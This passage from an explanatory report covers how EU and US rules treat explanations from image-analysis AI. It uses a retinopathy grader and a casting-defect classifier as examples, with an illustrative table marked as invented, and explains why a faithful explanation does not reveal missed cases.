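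The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may give patients a separate right. If a screening programme discharged people with no human involved, and this significantly affected them, they could ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that giving someone only a complex formula does not satisfy this right. A faithful concept explanation could be part of the answer, but the GDPR doesn't prescribe one either.

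### How US rules treat image analysis

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them. Another is that the software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. A retinopathy classifier analyses such images, so it remains a medical device even if a clinician can review every finding behind its grade.

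A program that matches an ophthalmologist's typed findings to a published guideline might qualify for the exemption. A concept bottleneck model that extracts the same findings from a photograph does not, even if its final step is identical.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The agency advises developers to describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the algorithm's logic in plain language, and the data and studies behind it, so that a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. The advice is non-binding and concerns software that might be exempt, but most of it would also help someone reviewing an image classifier.

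Eye-screening software is subject to a more specific binding rule, 21 CFR 886.1100. It requires clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, a training programme on taking good images, and tests of how that training affects users. The labelling must include warnings about image quality and interpreting the results. The rule does not require an explanation of each result.

Two other FDA documents cover transparency, and neither is binding. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles that call for developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA warns that explanation tools and visualisations can mislead users if developers have not designed and validated them for those users. The FDA recommends testing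 these tools and visualisations, which is more specific than any requirement for explanations in Articles 13 and 14.

### What documentation of an explanation can support

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the technical documentation of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the requirements for such systems. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the oversight measures and the technical means that help users interpret outputs. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. A foundry whose classifier is not high-risk can keep similar records voluntarily, for instance if a customer wants to audit its inspections.

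The entries below are invented, but they show how specific such a record can be.

| | Retinopathy grader | Casting inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user of the explanation | Ophthalmologists who confirm referrals | The engineer who audits the classifier, not the inspector at the belt |
| What it shows | Whether haemorrhages are present and where, but not how many | Groups of image regions, each with a score for "defective" |
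| Test | Covering all haemorrhages in 200 photographs lowered the concept below its threshold in 184 | Extraction on all training images, then a run of the classifier on sound and defective parts from every mould |
| Known failures | In 16 of the 200 photographs the concept stayed "present"; the model often misses new vessels | The method can't isolate a cue that affects the whole image, such as a camera setting |
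| What is still necessary | A clinical study with the intended patients and cameras | A measured miss rate and physical tests of the castings |

The covering test supports only the claim that when the grader reports a haemorrhage, the report usually depends on haemorrhages in the photograph. It doesn't show how many patients the grader misses. If 100 of 1,000 people screened need a referral and the grader detects 85 of them, 15 go home untreated. The display might show no findings for those 15, and all 15 explanations could be faithful, because the network did not detect anything. Only a clinical study that compares the grades with an independent diagnosis would reveal those patients. The provider would also have to repeat the covering test after retraining the network.

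The casting record would help an auditor check for a leak like the one at Deevio, because it shows which moulds the images came from. It would not establish how many defective parts the classifier misses. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1%, the factory would have to run some 300 representative defective parts through it without a miss. Even that result would cover only defects a camera can detect. A photograph of the surface doesn't show a pore inside the metal, so the factory still needs X-rays or tests that cut or break sample parts.
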